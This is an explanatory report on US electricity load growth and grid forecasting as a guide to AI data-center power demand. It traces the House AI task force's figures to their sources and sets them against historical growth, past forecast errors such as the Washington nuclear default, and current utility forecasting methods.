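# US electricity load growth and grid planning as a guide to AI data-center power demand

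## What the House task force said about AI and electricity

Electricity load is the electricity that customers draw from the grid, and load growth is how much it increases from year to year. Utilities have to plan for load growth well ahead because the grid stores little electricity and power plants and transmission lines take years to build. For about two decades, American utilities had very little growth to plan for. Then, in the early 2020s, companies began to announce new factories and large numbers of data centers, the buildings full of computers that run cloud services and AI models. The people who run the grid again had to work out how much load was coming, how soon, and what to build for it.

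The House of Representatives took up the problem as part of a wider look at AI. Its Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence had 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, and was chaired by Republican Jay Obernolte and co-chaired by Democrat Ted Lieu, both of California. It released its final report on December 17, 2024. *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025) describes its purpose as setting out the regulatory standards and congressional action that AI requires. The energy section, on pages 162 to 175 of the 273-page report, treats AI's power demand as a matter of load growth and grid planning, with data centers as customers that the grid must expand to serve.

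### Energy use, peak load and load factor

Energy use is the electricity customers consume over a period. National totals are given in terawatt-hours (TWh), each a billion kilowatt-hours. Peak load is the highest demand at any one moment, measured in watts. One gigawatt (GW) is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Planners use the energy total to work out how much electricity plants must generate over the year, and peak load to work out how many plants and lines the grid needs. There must be enough of both to meet the highest hour of demand on the hottest afternoon.

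Load factor is average load divided by peak load, so a customer that uses power steadily all year has a high load factor. In *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running*, Wilson, Meyer and colleagues (2025) put the load factor of the US grid at about 60%. For large data centers, they cite 82% at Dominion, the utility that serves much of northern Virginia, and a planning figure of 80% at Duke Energy in the Carolinas.

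A town whose load peaks at 100 megawatts (0.1 gigawatts) and averages 60 uses about 0.53 TWh over the 8,760 hours of a year. If a data center opens nearby that also peaks at 100 megawatts but averages 80, it adds about 0.70 TWh. If both peaks fall at the same moment, peak load doubles, energy use rises by 133%, and the load factor rises from 60% to 70%. Data centers therefore tend to raise energy use faster than peak load, so the growth rate of one is a poor substitute for the growth rate of the other.

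### The argument of the energy chapter

The task force wrote that US electricity use had grown by about 0.5% a year for two decades and should now grow by at least 0.9% a year. The forecast of growth over the next five years had risen from 2.6% to 4.7% in a single year. Data centers used about 4% of US electricity in 2024 and were expected to use between 4.6% and 9.1% by 2030.

Some regions expected much faster growth than the country as a whole. The task force members gave the example of PJM, the grid operator that runs the grid and plans for its reliability in 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois and in the District of Columbia. PJM expected growth of 2.4% a year to 2034. Its territory includes northern Virginia, which has a dense cluster of data centers. *Powering Intelligence* (2024), a report by the power industry's nonprofit Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), estimates that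 they used about a quarter of the whole state's electricity in 2023.

Then comes timing, on which most of the argument rests. A developer can build a data center in one to two years. The members gave five to ten years for a power plant and 15 to 20 for a transmission line. On those figures, a utility that waits for a data center to commit before it starts on a power plant will finish the plant three to nine years after the customer wanted to switch on. The only way to be on time is to build before the load exists, on the strength of a load forecast, and for a transmission line the forecast would have to look more than a decade ahead. (Whether the lead times are right is a separate matter. EPRI gives "four or more years" for transmission.)

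The task force members saw no easy way to increase the electricity supply. Older plants are retiring just as demand picks up. Wind and solar alone will not fill the gap, because their output depends on the weather and data centers also run at night. New nuclear reactors would suit such a steady load very well, but the task force did not count on them in the near term. PJM had already given a similar warning with its 2024 forecast, saying that plant retirements and slow replacement would strain reliability in its region by 2030.

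### Two figures traced to their sources

The rise from 2.6% to 4.7% comes from *The Era of Flat Power Demand is Over* (Wilson and Zimmerman, 2023), a study by the consulting firm Grid Strategies. They added up the forecasts that utilities and grid operators file every year with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. Their notes on method say they mainly used summer peak load, although their summary uses the term "electricity demand", which could mean either measure. The 4.7% matches the expected growth in the national summer peak, which planners forecast would rise by 38 GW, from about 814 GW to 852 GW in 2028.

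The task force's other national growth figure, at least 0.9% a year, comes from the same forecast as the 4.7% figure. Wilson and Zimmerman give the annual rate as 0.93%, which compounds to 4.7% over five years, so the two figures are one piece of evidence. Both are for peak load, while the 0.5% that the members cite alongside them is for energy use.

The 0.5% figure is a reasonable description of past growth. Wilson and colleagues put average growth in energy use at 0.8% a year in the 2000s and 0.2% in the 2010s. Wilson and Zimmerman also give a figure of 0.5%, but theirs is the growth that planners had been forecasting over the previous decade, not the growth in what customers actually used.

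The mix-up probably made the task force's case look weaker than it was, because a peak forecast understates growth in energy use if new customers have higher load factors than old ones. PJM forecast annual growth of 2.4% for energy, 1.7% for the summer peak and 2% for the winter peak. The task force used the energy figure for PJM but a peak figure for the nation, so its contrast between the two (2.4% against 0.9%) is too large. Comparing summer peaks gives 1.7% against 0.9%. PJM also attributed its growth to electric vehicles and industrial electrification as well as to data centers, and it was planning for light-duty electric vehicles in its territory to increase from about 500,000 in 2024 to about 23 million in 2039.

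By late 2025, national growth forecasts for energy use and peak load had diverged considerably. Wilson and colleagues found planners forecasting growth of 5.7% a year in energy use and 3.7% in peak load. The researchers think part of that gap is not real. Together, the two rates imply a load factor of 96% for the new load, well above what large data centers achieve, and the researchers suspect that some planners assume too high a value.

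The range of 4.6% to 9.1% for data centers comes from EPRI, but the task force mislabeled it as a share of "energy use". EPRI's figures are shares of US electricity. Energy use usually also includes gasoline for cars and gas for furnaces, so 9.1% of it would be a far larger amount. The starting point of about 4% is also a share of electricity, and EPRI gives it for 2023, a year earlier than the task force does. That figure is about right: the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) gives 176 TWh for 2023, or 4.4% of US electricity, citing Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and excluding cryptocurrency mining.

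The task force's range comes from four EPRI scenarios, in which data centers' energy use grows by 3.7%, 5%, 10% or 15% a year from 2023 to 2030 while all other load grows by 1% a year. The lowest rate is taken from a projection of the industry's financial growth made before ChatGPT was released, so the bottom of the range, 4.6%, assumes that the generative AI boom has almost no effect by 2030. The highest scenario assumes that AI applications spread quickly and that computers do not become much more efficient. In that scenario, data centers use about 2.7 times as much energy in 2030 as in 2023.

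The totals in these scenarios imply that US electricity use will grow by about 1.1% a year in EPRI's lowest case and 1.8% in its highest, both above the task force's 0.9%. The members were wise to write "at least" 0.9%, since other forecasts were higher too. *Solar generation expected to grow 21% this year, 18% in 2027* (Walton, 2026) reported in September that the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, expected growth of 2% in both 2026 and 2027.

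EPRI has since replaced the range. Its *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) projects that data centers will use 9% to 17% of US electricity by 2030, so the task force's upper limit of 9.1% is now roughly the low end. Instead of assuming growth rates, as in the earlier estimate, the researchers counted actual projects and estimated how many would open in time. According to EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026), the low case includes most of the data centers now under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning. The middle case, at 13%, includes everything under construction, three quarters of the projects in advanced planning and a tenth of those in early planning.

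None of these figures isolates AI, and the task force's discussion of AI's power demand was mostly about data centers in general. EPRI estimated in 2024 that AI applications used 10% to 20% of data centers' electricity, which would have been less than 1% of the US total, but said the share was rising fast. As of late 2025, Wilson and colleagues had found no public utility forecast that tracked AI load separately.

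### Recommendations on data and cost

Several of the recommendations follow from this shortage of information. The task force wanted better tracking of how much power AI data centers use, with companies reporting it voluntarily, and agreed metrics and definitions so that companies' figures could be compared. The request is modest but sensible, because grid planners who don't know how much of its contracted power an existing data center draws, or when, have to guess the load factor of the next one.

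The government has begun to act on data-center energy reporting. In March 2026 EIA (2026) launched three pilot studies in Texas, Washington state and the area of northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It identified 196 companies and planned to ask each for the energy sources, electricity consumption and other characteristics of at least one data center. EIA explained in a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren that the federal clearance it used for the pilots allows only voluntary responses. In April Senator Warren's office (2026) published EIA's reply to her and Senator Josh Hawley, in which the agency said it planned a mandatory survey once the pilots ended, no later than September 30. A mandatory survey goes further than the task force did and is likely to be more useful, since the companies most willing to volunteer figures may not be typical.

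The task force also recommended that the customers who benefit from new infrastructure bear most of its cost. Utilities normally recover what they spend on plants and lines through the rates all their customers pay. If a utility builds for a data center that opens late, at half the promised size, or never, households and shops can end up paying for idle equipment. The task force's principle is attractive but takes some work to apply, because a line built for one data center will often carry power for its neighbors too. One tool is the large-load tariff, which sets special terms, such as deposits, minimum bills, and fees for leaving early, for any single customer big enough to need its own grid study. These terms also make it expensive to request power that a customer may never use, so they affect the quality of forecasts as well as fairness.

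### The missing history

The task force members wrote that electricity growth would reach "a rate not seen for decades", but their chapter looks back only about twenty years, to the start of the flat period. It doesn't mention any earlier boom. According to Wilson and colleagues, energy use grew by 8.5% a year in the 1950s, about nine times the minimum rate the task force gave. A reader who knows only the flat years will take growth of 1% or 2% for an emergency, though it might seem modest to someone who remembers 1960. However, utilities in 1960 had advantages that today's utilities may lack.

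The chapter also has no record of how past forecasts turned out. This omission is more serious because the whole case for building early depends on forecasts, which can be wrong in either direction. They can also change quickly. The national forecast of five-year peak growth rose from 38 GW in 2023 to 166 GW in 2025, while PJM lowered its near-term outlook in January 2026, partly because it had begun to vet data-center requests more strictly, as the American Public Power Association (2026) reported. Building early means idle plants and higher bills if utilities have usually forecast too much growth, but it protects against shortages at a low cost if they have usually forecast too little. The chapter also presents lead times as fixed, with no indication of whether they used to be shorter.

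Elsewhere in its report, the task force advised policymakers to ask whether an AI issue is new, is an old one that AI has changed, or is one to which AI makes no real difference. The answer may differ for each part of the electricity problem. Rapid growth may simply be an old condition that has come back. Forecasting may be an old difficulty that AI has changed, now that a single customer can draw as much power as 80,000 to 800,000 homes (EPRI's equivalent for a typical new data center) and can arrive within two years. The time it takes to get a transmission line approved may have very little to do with which customers are waiting for it.

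## How fast US electricity use has grown since 1950

Americans used about 13 times as much electricity in 2020 as in 1950, and about nine tenths of the increase came before 2000. Growth was slowest in the two decades that the task force described.

### Growth by decade

According to Wilson and colleagues, US electricity use grew by an average of 8.5% a year in the 1950s, as households bought new appliances, and 7.4% a year in the 1960s, as air conditioning spread. Growth slowed to 4.2% in the 1970s, 3.0% in the 1980s and 2.4% in the 1990s. It then nearly stopped, falling to 0.8% in the 2000s and 0.2% in the 2010s, as people replaced ordinary light bulbs first with compact fluorescents and then with LEDs.

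Jonathan Koomey, in *Our latest summary and graphs about US energy, electricity, and GDP*, compares electricity use with economic output since 1950. Electricity use grew faster than the economy until the oil shocks of the 1970s, because homes and factories were still switching to electricity. The two then grew at almost the same rate for two decades. In the mid-1990s, electricity use began growing more slowly than the economy. Light bulbs can't fully explain the slowdown, because it started several years before the decade that Wilson and colleagues associate with compact fluorescents.

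Utilities forecast growth of 5.7% a year from 2025 to 2030, which would be the fastest since the 1960s. Data centers account for about 55% of the growth in peak load that utilities expect, and factories for about 20%. The rest comes from oil, gas and mining, electric vehicles, and heating and other uses in buildings.

### Doubling time

If electricity use grows by a fraction g each year, then after T years it is (1 + g)^T times as large. Setting that equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives the doubling time:

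T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

The doubling time in years is ln(2), about 0.693, divided by ln(1 + annual growth rate). At 8.5% growth, ln(1.085) is about 0.0816, so electricity use doubles in 8.5 years. It doubles in 12.5 years at 5.7% growth and in 139 years at the task force's 0.5%.

A typical utility's sales doubled between 1950 and 1959 and doubled again before 1970. At 0.5% a year, sales would grow by only 22% in 40 years. Electricity use growing at 5.7% a year would double in about 12.5 years, before a transmission line started today could be finished, if the task force's estimate of 15 to 20 years is right.

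### Percentages and terawatt-hours

US electricity generation grew much faster in percentage terms in the 1950s and 1960s than in the next three decades, but the annual increase in TWh was smaller because the grid was smaller. Hannah Ritchie's *How unprecedented is power demand growth in the United States?* charts generation since 1950 and shows that it rose by only about 40 TWh a year in the earlier period, compared with closer to 100 TWh a year in the later one.

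These round figures can be checked against energy use. The national total was a record 4,195 TWh in 2025, according to EIA data in TechNews' *EIA：美國 2026、2027 年用電量續創新高，商業用電首超住宅* (2026). Applying Wilson and colleagues' growth rates backward from that total gives the additions below, to the nearest 5 TWh. Ritchie's figure looks right for the 1950s, too low for the 1960s and somewhat high for the later decades.

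| Period | Average growth a year | Doubling time | Average addition a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 8.5% | 8.5 years | 40 TWh |
| 1960s | 7.4% | 9.7 years | 70 TWh |
| 1970s | 4.2% | 16.8 years | 70 TWh |
| 1980s | 3.0% | 23.4 years | 70 TWh |
| 1990s | 2.4% | 29.2 years | 75 TWh |
| 2000s | 0.8% | 87 years | 30 TWh |
| 2010s | 0.2% | 347 years | 10 TWh |
| 2025–2030 (utilities' forecasts) | 5.7% | 12.5 years | 270 TWh |

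US electricity use grew by roughly the same amount every year from 1960 to 2000. The growth rate fell from 7.4% to 2.4% mainly because the total kept getting bigger.

At today's level of use, growth of 2.4% adds about 100 TWh a year. Growth of 5.7% would add about 240 TWh in the first year and 300 TWh in the fifth. The average over those five years would be nearly four times what the country added in a typical year between 1960 and 2000.

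### The argument that the country has grown faster before

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Last Great Electrical Buildout and Our Future* (2026) makes the optimistic case. In 1951 President Truman warned of increasing electricity shortages across the country. Utilities then expanded generating capacity by 9.5% a year through the decade, and the real price of electricity fell, although regions that built too little had brownouts. The essay calls growth of 5.7% "a return to normal".

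"Normal" growth here has to mean growth in the 1950s and 1960s, because no decade since then has averaged more than 4.2% a year. Fast growth would also not necessarily lower prices again. The foundation credits the earlier fall in prices to cheap coal and hydropower, more efficient plants, and regulation that passed the savings on to customers.

Rob Gramlich, president of Grid Strategies, who cowrote the study behind the 5.7% figure, told Axios that the load is far larger now than in the 1970s and 1980s. He called the magnitude "relatively large and possibly unprecedented".

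Ritchie's later charts support him, although she is skeptical of alarm at first. She took a McKinsey forecast of 3.5% growth a year to 2040 and found the percentage unremarkable, but it would mean adding 150 to 250 TWh every year. The country has added more than 150 TWh in single years, but many of them were rebounds from a drop the year before, and it has never sustained that pace. Growth at the utilities' 5.7% would start near the top of her range.

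Percentages are probably the better guide to what the country can afford, because a larger economy can pay for more power plants, but they are less useful for judging what it can build soon. Wilson and colleagues estimate that 5.7% growth would require planning and building plants and lines at more than six times the recent rate. In 1955, utilities were already expanding quickly and only had to continue.

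### Growth since 2024

Actual growth has been far below 5.7%, though fast by recent standards. Koomey finds no growth between 2018 and 2023, then 2.1% in 2024 and 2.4% in 2025. His figures include rooftop solar output, which electricity sales figures leave out. He sees no evidence of "explosive" growth nationally, but says use is rising much faster in some regions, particularly PJM and ERCOT, the grid operator for most of Texas.

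In October, EIA forecast that electricity consumption would keep growing, by 2.2% in 2026 and 1.6% in 2027, according to Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026). EIA released the newest edition of its *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) on November 10. Four days later, EconoTimes' *U.S. Power Generation Growth Set to Slow in 2027* (2026) reported that the agency expected generation to grow by 2.7% in 2026 and 1.2% in 2027. Generation and consumption can grow at different rates in a single year, but EIA expects growth in both to slow in 2027.

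Koomey's figures and the October forecast together imply average growth of about 2.1% a year from 2023 to 2027. That is more than double the task force's minimum of 0.9%, although the minimum was for peak load. Energy use had already grown by 0.9% a year from 2021 to 2024, according to Wilson and colleagues, so the minimum was no higher than the recent growth rate.

The same average is well under half of the 5.7% a year that utilities forecast, which would raise energy use by 32% between 2025 and 2030. If EIA is right about 2026 and 2027, use would have to grow by 8.3% a year from 2028 to 2030 to reach the utilities' forecast, almost as fast as in the 1950s. This is one reason to suspect that the utilities' forecasts are too high.

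Businesses are now leading the growth. Enerdata reports that electricity use in the commercial sector, which includes data centers, grew by 2.9% in 2025, and that EIA expects growth of 3.7% in 2026 and 2.8% in 2027. Walton reported that EIA's forecast for 2026 had been 3.3% a month earlier. EIA also expects growth in industrial electricity use to rise from 0.7% in 2025 to 2.7% in 2027. TechNews reports that commercial customers are overtaking households in electricity use for the first time.

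### Data centers' own energy use

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimates data centers' energy use by counting the servers and chips that companies have bought, estimating how much power each one draws, and adding cooling and other overheads. The lab put the total at 58 TWh in 2014 and 176 TWh in 2023. *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026) reports the lab's figure for 2018 as 76 TWh, or 1.9% of US electricity.

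From 2018 to 2023, data centers' electricity use grew by about 18% a year, more than twice the national rate in the 1950s. National use didn't grow over those five years, so all other customers together must have cut theirs by about 100 TWh.

The lab's first forecast, from December 2024, was that data centers would use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028, or 6.7% to 12% of US electricity. Smith (2025), in *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, warned that chip orders and buildings under construction can support a forecast for three or four years, and that longer forecasts are much more speculative.

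In the lab's June 2026 update, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) estimated that data centers used 192 TWh of electricity in 2024, or 4.7% of the national total. This was at the low end of what the lab had expected, mainly because newer sales data showed fewer AI chips. Data-center use rose by a little more than 16 TWh from 2023, which was only about a fifth of the roughly 85 TWh increase in total US use.

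Estimates of data-center electricity use in 2025 vary widely. Crosier and colleagues give more than 200 TWh, or 4.8% of the US total, but they credit the figure to the lab's December 2024 report, so it must be a projection. Canary Media reported nearly 313 TWh, citing the Energy Institute, an industry body. The difference of more than 100 TWh is about as large as the growth in all US electricity use that year. The lower figure is more plausible, because reaching 313 TWh from the lab's 176 TWh in 2023 would have required growth of a third in each of two years, and the lab found growth of only about a tenth in 2024.

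Smith and colleagues expect much faster growth. Their central estimate is that data centers will use 464 TWh in 2028 and 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8% of US electricity. The range for 2030 is 521 to 843 TWh. In the central case, data centers would add about 76 TWh a year from 2024 to 2030, as much as the entire country added in a typical year between 1960 and 2000.

Data centers' share of national growth depends on how fast other electricity use grows. Smith and colleagues calculate a share of 33% from 2024 to 2030, while Marshall (2026), in *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*, gives more than 40% over the next five years. The 33% figure is based on grid planners' forecasts, which imply that all other use will rise by 24% in six years. If other use grew by 1% a year instead, as EPRI assumed in its 2024 scenarios, data centers would account for about two thirds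 of the growth. National use would then grow by about 2.7% a year, so even a tripling of data centers' energy use would not by itself bring national growth to 5.7%.

Longer-range projections change quickly. James (2026), in *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035*, reported in July that BloombergNEF had raised its 2035 forecast for data-center power demand to 194 GW, from 106 GW seven months earlier. The 106 GW forecast was already 36% higher than the firm's April 2025 forecast.

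### How this boom differs from the 1950s

The growth of the 1950s and 1960s came from millions of households whose purchases averaged out, so planners did not need to predict what any one family would buy. Data centers are far fewer than households, and each uses far more power. EconoTimes' *U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers Used 1.8% of Electricity in 2024-25* (2026) describes a Harvard-led study that found that 403 hyperscale data centers, the very large sites that serve cloud and AI companies, used 82 TWh in a year. Wilson and colleagues report that the average proposed data center doubled from 150 to 300 megawatts between 2023 and 2024, compared with 30 to 60 megawatts for the average one in operation.

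Crosier and colleagues model new data centers in Texas as random arrivals, about 26 a year, with sizes that follow those of existing and planned sites. The average arrival adds 0.225 GW, but the standard deviation is 1.54 GW because a few projects are enormous. The state gains an average of 6 GW a year. In this kind of model, the variance of the yearly total is the number of arrivals times the sum of the squared average and the squared standard deviation of their sizes. That is about 65 GW², so the standard deviation of the yearly total is about 8 GW, which is larger than the average.

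If the same 6 GW came from two million independently bought air conditioners of 3 kilowatts each, the standard deviation would be about 4 megawatts, roughly 2,000 times smaller. The real difference is smaller than this, because a heat wave or a recession affects many households at once, and companies usually build their largest campuses in stages. Still, a planner in Texas today cannot rely on averages the way a planner in 1960 could.

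The growth is also concentrated geographically. Wilson and colleagues find that six regions account for more than 80% of the growth in peak load that planners forecast to 2030, and that some smaller utilities expect their load to double. Doubling in five years means growing about 15% a year, far above the national rate even in the 1950s. In Texas, ERCOT forecast in 2025 that data centers for AI and cryptocurrency would add 33 GW by 2031, according to Crosier and colleagues. That equals 36% of the state's record peak load.

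The new load is also steadier. Air conditioners run hardest on summer afternoons, so they raised peak load more than annual energy use. Data centers do the reverse because they have high load factors. Planners expect the national load factor to rise from about 60% to 66% by 2030. They can cover a short peak with batteries or gas plants that seldom run, but steady load also needs plants that generate a lot of energy all year.

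Data centers' energy use also depends on how many AI chips manufacturers can make and how heavily customers use them. Smith and colleagues found that market analysts had cut their forecasts of chip shipments in 2030 by as much as half, while raising their forecasts of revenue, because manufacturers are selling fewer but more powerful chips. Such forecasts are based on orders that extend only six months to two years ahead. In Smith and colleagues' scenarios, chip use affects energy demand even more than chip supply does. Installing 15% fewer AI chips than expected lowers the 2030 estimate from 649 to 578 TWh. If the servers that answer users' requests are busy 30% of the time instead of 20%, and draw more power when idle, the estimate rises to 782 TWh.

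Demand for air conditioning had a natural limit because few homes needed a second system, and planners could count the homes that still had none. Computing has no such obvious limit. Chips keep getting more efficient, but growth in computing demand "more than offset these efficiency gains", according to the Berkeley researchers Marshall quotes. Demand could still level off if customers run out of uses for AI that are worth paying for, but planners have no similar count they can use to estimate when.

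## How utilities forecast demand and how far they have missed

US electricity use was easy to forecast when it was growing fastest. Sales were doubling about every ten years, or growing about 7% a year, and planners simply extended the trend in past sales. According to GAO's *Electricity Planning* (1980), a report by Congress's audit agency, this method gave reasonable results throughout the 1950s and 1960s. It worked because energy was cheap, the economy grew steadily, and the price of electricity changed little relative to the prices of other fuels.

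The 1973 oil embargo ended those conditions. Fuel and construction costs pushed up the price of electricity, the economy went into recession, and customers began to conserve. Total sales fell in 1974, and later growth stayed well below the pace of the 1960s. A utility that projected 7% annual growth for ten years would have planned to sell 97% more electricity. If its sales grew 3% a year instead, it would have sold only 34% more, and its system would have been 46% larger than its customers needed.

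Much smaller forecasting errors were expensive too. In 1980, utilities expected peak load to grow by 4.3% a year through 1989, which meant building about 233 GW of new plants for $333 billion. GAO calculated that if annual growth were one percentage point higher or lower, the capacity needed would change by more than 70 GW and its cost by more than $108 billion.

### Too high, then too low

The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), an industry body, has published national demand forecasts based on utilities' own since 1974. In *The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future*, Nelson, Peck and Uhler (1989) compared these forecasts, all of which had proved too high, with forecasts from simple, well-established models to see whether planners should have better predicted the slowdown in demand growth. The "fan" is the shape the NERC forecasts make on a chart, with each year's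 line flatter than the last.

*Analysis of Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand* (Hudson, 1993) reports that utilities forecast ten-year demand growth of 5.7% a year in 1977 and about 2% a year by the late 1980s. They lowered their forecast every year from 1977 to 1987. Forecasters who make full use of what they know should revise upward about as often as downward. If upward and downward revisions were equally likely, the chance of ten cuts in a row would be about one in a thousand.

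EPRI's *NERC summary load forecasts*, a study of the forecasts from 1974 to 1983, attributes their overestimates of demand partly to an unexpected economic slowdown. It also suggests that either high electricity prices lasted longer than planners expected, or planners underestimated how much customers would cut back in response. Underestimating that response would be a flaw in the forecasting method rather than bad luck with prices.

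GAO's evidence suggests that the method was at least partly to blame and that better forecasts were possible at the time. In its 1979 survey, only 14 of 41 states said their utilities stated their assumptions about electricity prices in their forecasts. Nineteen states had made their own forecasts or analyses, and most of these were significantly lower than the utilities' forecasts. California's forecasts led utilities there to cut their 20-year supply plans by 8 GW.

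Planners then erred in the opposite direction, lowering their growth forecast for 1984–85 even though demand had revived in late 1983. *Current utility long-term forecasts of electric demand*, an article from the time, notes that utilities attributed the revival to the weather and may have overlooked falling real prices. They had earlier missed the effect of rising prices as well.

Public Utilities Fortnightly's *NERC's Cloudy Crystal Ball* (2004) checked the national forecasts made since 1983 and found that every one that could be tested had underestimated growth in the summer peak. A reader objected in Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Letters to the Editor* that planners assume average weather, while actual peaks depend on how hot the summer is. Weather can distort the comparison for any single year, but hot and cool summers should roughly cancel out over two decades. Energy use also grew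 faster than forecast. Planners in the late 1980s expected growth of about 2% a year, and it averaged 2.4% in the 1990s. Hudson adds that many utilities had a motive to forecast low, because a modest underestimate reduced the pressure from regulators to commit to large plants with long lead times.

In the 2000s the forecasts were too high again. Carvallo, Larsen and colleagues studied twelve western utilities and found that most of their mid-2000s forecasts overestimated both energy use and peak load, largely because planners expected too much economic growth. More complex methods were only mildly associated with better accuracy. The Rocky Mountain Institute found that forecasts had consistently run about 1% a year too high, or about 10% over a decade, according to Utility Dive.

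The 2022 forecasts now look too low. Planners then expected peak load to grow by about 0.5% a year, but energy use grew by 0.9% a year from 2021 to 2024, according to Wilson and colleagues, and faster in 2025. The record therefore doesn't support marking down every forecast by a fixed amount. Planners have tended to err in the same direction for years at a time, and to do worst when conditions change, as they are now.

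### Five nuclear plants in Washington state

The best-known failure of trend forecasting happened in the Pacific Northwest. Demand there had grown 7% a year for two decades, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact*, and the region was running out of good dam sites. The Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that sells power from the dams on the Columbia River, warned of shortages and urged utilities to build nuclear plants. The Washington Public Power Supply System, which 17 public utilities had formed in 1957, began building five.

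A history by the Northwest Power and Conservation Council, the region's planning agency, shows that the forecasts were partly circular. Bonneville prepared forecasts for many small utilities that had no forecasters. Those utilities reported the numbers to a regional committee, which added them up and sent the total back to Bonneville. The apparent agreement among dozens of utilities was therefore partly a repetition of Bonneville's own forecasts. The forecasts were too high by 600 to 1,600 megawatts a year, or the output of half to one and a half nuclear plants.

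In January 1976, a study for the city of Seattle concluded that customers would use less electricity as its price rose, and that conservation could replace some new plants. That July, Seattle decided to stay out of plants 4 and 5, while 88 other utilities signed contracts to pay for the two plants even if they were never finished.

The estimated cost of the five plants rose from $5 billion in 1975 to $24 billion in 1981. Bonneville, which had guaranteed the debt on the first three, raised its rates more than sixfold between 1979 and 1983. The Supply System abandoned plants 4 and 5 in January 1982. In June 1983, Washington's Supreme Court ruled that public utilities in the state had lacked the authority to sign the contracts. That August, the Supply System defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds, then the largest municipal default in US history.

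Bondholders eventually got back about 10 cents on the dollar, according to The Bond Buyer's *WPPSS*. Only plant 2 opened, in 1984, and Bonneville's customers will be paying off the debt on the first three plants until 2044.

The default resulted from both bad forecasts and cost overruns. The forecasts persuaded utilities to sign up, and the overruns then pushed demand further below the forecasts, because customers who had to pay for the overruns used less electricity. If the plants had come in on budget, the region would probably have had an expensive surplus of power instead of a financial collapse.

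### Forecasts of computing's power use

Forecasters have a mixed record on computers as well. In 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that the internet already used about 8% of US electricity, and that half the grid could be powering the digital economy within a decade. Koomey, then at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, and his colleagues checked the numbers and found that Huber and Mills had overestimated the internet's electricity use about eightfold.

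In 2007, the Environmental Protection Agency projected that data centers' energy use would rise from 61 TWh in 2006 to more than 100 TWh in 2011 if trends continued. Actual use stayed far below that level, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory now estimates that it was 58 TWh in 2014. A recession had slowed server purchases, and companies had learned to do more work on each server.

In 2016 the laboratory, with Koomey as a co-author, projected that data-center use would stay almost flat, at about 73 TWh in 2020. That was close to the actual figure. *Separating fact from fiction in data center electricity forecasts* (Koomey 2026) puts data centers at nearly 80 TWh in 2020, or about 2% of US electricity. By 2023 their share had risen to 4.4%.

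Koomey still warns against the "common tendency to overestimate" computing's energy use. The forecasts of 1999 and 2007 did overestimate it, but anyone who relied on his warning in 2020 would not have anticipated the boom that followed.

### Adding up the requests

A trend line can't predict a new kind of customer. Utilities now forecast data centers project by project, starting with interconnection requests, the applications that developers file to connect to the grid. The usual steps are:

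1. Add up the power that developers have requested, by the date they want it.
2. Remove or discount the projects that may never open.
3. Reduce the rest to the share of requested power that data centers actually use.
4. Move the start dates back to allow for delays.

RMI's *Planners Have Tools to Manage Large Load Forecast Uncertainty. Are They Working?* describes how ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, checked large loads that were due to start between 2022 and 2024. They were about 220 days late on average, and data centers reached only about half the load they had requested. In its 2025 forecast, ERCOT therefore counted half of each request and assumed contracted loads would start 180 days late.

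If a data-center developer has a contract for 1,000 megawatts starting January 1, 2028, ERCOT's adjustments would cut the load in its forecast to 500 megawatts and delay the start to June 29. The project's contribution to the 2028 summer peak forecast would fall by half. Its contribution to the year's energy forecast would fall by about three quarters, because the forecast would include half the power for about half the year. If the contract began on July 1 instead, the delay would remove the project from that summer's peak forecast.

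ERCOT's adjusted forecast for 2030 included 37% of the load requested across all projects. The share is below half at least partly because the delay pushes some projects past 2030.

Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues, in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, used meter readings from 54 Texas data centers to test the assumption about how much of their approved connections data centers use. On average, a site's highest load leveled off at 40% to 50% of its approved connection after about two years, which supports ERCOT's figure. A data center with a high load factor can still use only half its connection. But only six of the 54 were large AI sites, and the newest AI data centers might use more of the capacity they request.

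There is also reason to think ERCOT's forecast is too high. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that ERCOT applied lessons from projects due in 2022–2024 to projects due as late as 2032, which have more time to be delayed or canceled. The researchers instead started from publicly announced projects and checked a sample of them. Their forecast of data-center load stays close to ERCOT's through 2027 and then grows much more slowly.

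They also expect data centers to add only 14 GW to load during Texas's summer peak hours in 2035, although the sites' connections would total 48 GW. Most sites never use their full connection, and they don't all peak at the same time, so a planner who added up the connections would build far too much.

### Making developers commit

The second step, deciding which projects are real, is the hardest. As of May 2026, Georgia Power's list of possible large loads for 2032 totaled more than 68 GW, about four times the highest load the utility has ever served. RMI found that more than 60 GW of that total was still in early review, without binding commitments.

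PJM tightened its rules for counting projects with its 2026 forecast. A project due within three years now counts only if the developer has made a firm commitment, such as a service agreement or a commitment to build. PJM counts only part of a later project's load unless there is evidence such as control of a site or money committed. These rules are one reason PJM lowered its near-term forecast in January.

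A large-load tariff leads developers to withdraw requests for projects they are unlikely to build. Developers had asked AEP Ohio for 30 GW, nearly three times its typical peak load of 10.5 GW, before state regulators approved such a tariff in 2025. It requires data-center developers to show that they can pay, cover nonrefundable study fees, and pay exit fees if they break their contracts.

Published figures for what happened next differ because some count requests and others count contracts. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that requests fell to 13 GW. RMI reports that developers signed new contracts for 5.6 GW, which raised AEP Ohio's total under contract from 12.2 GW to 17.8 GW. The contracted load is larger than the utility's current peak, but it is due to arrive gradually through 2035.

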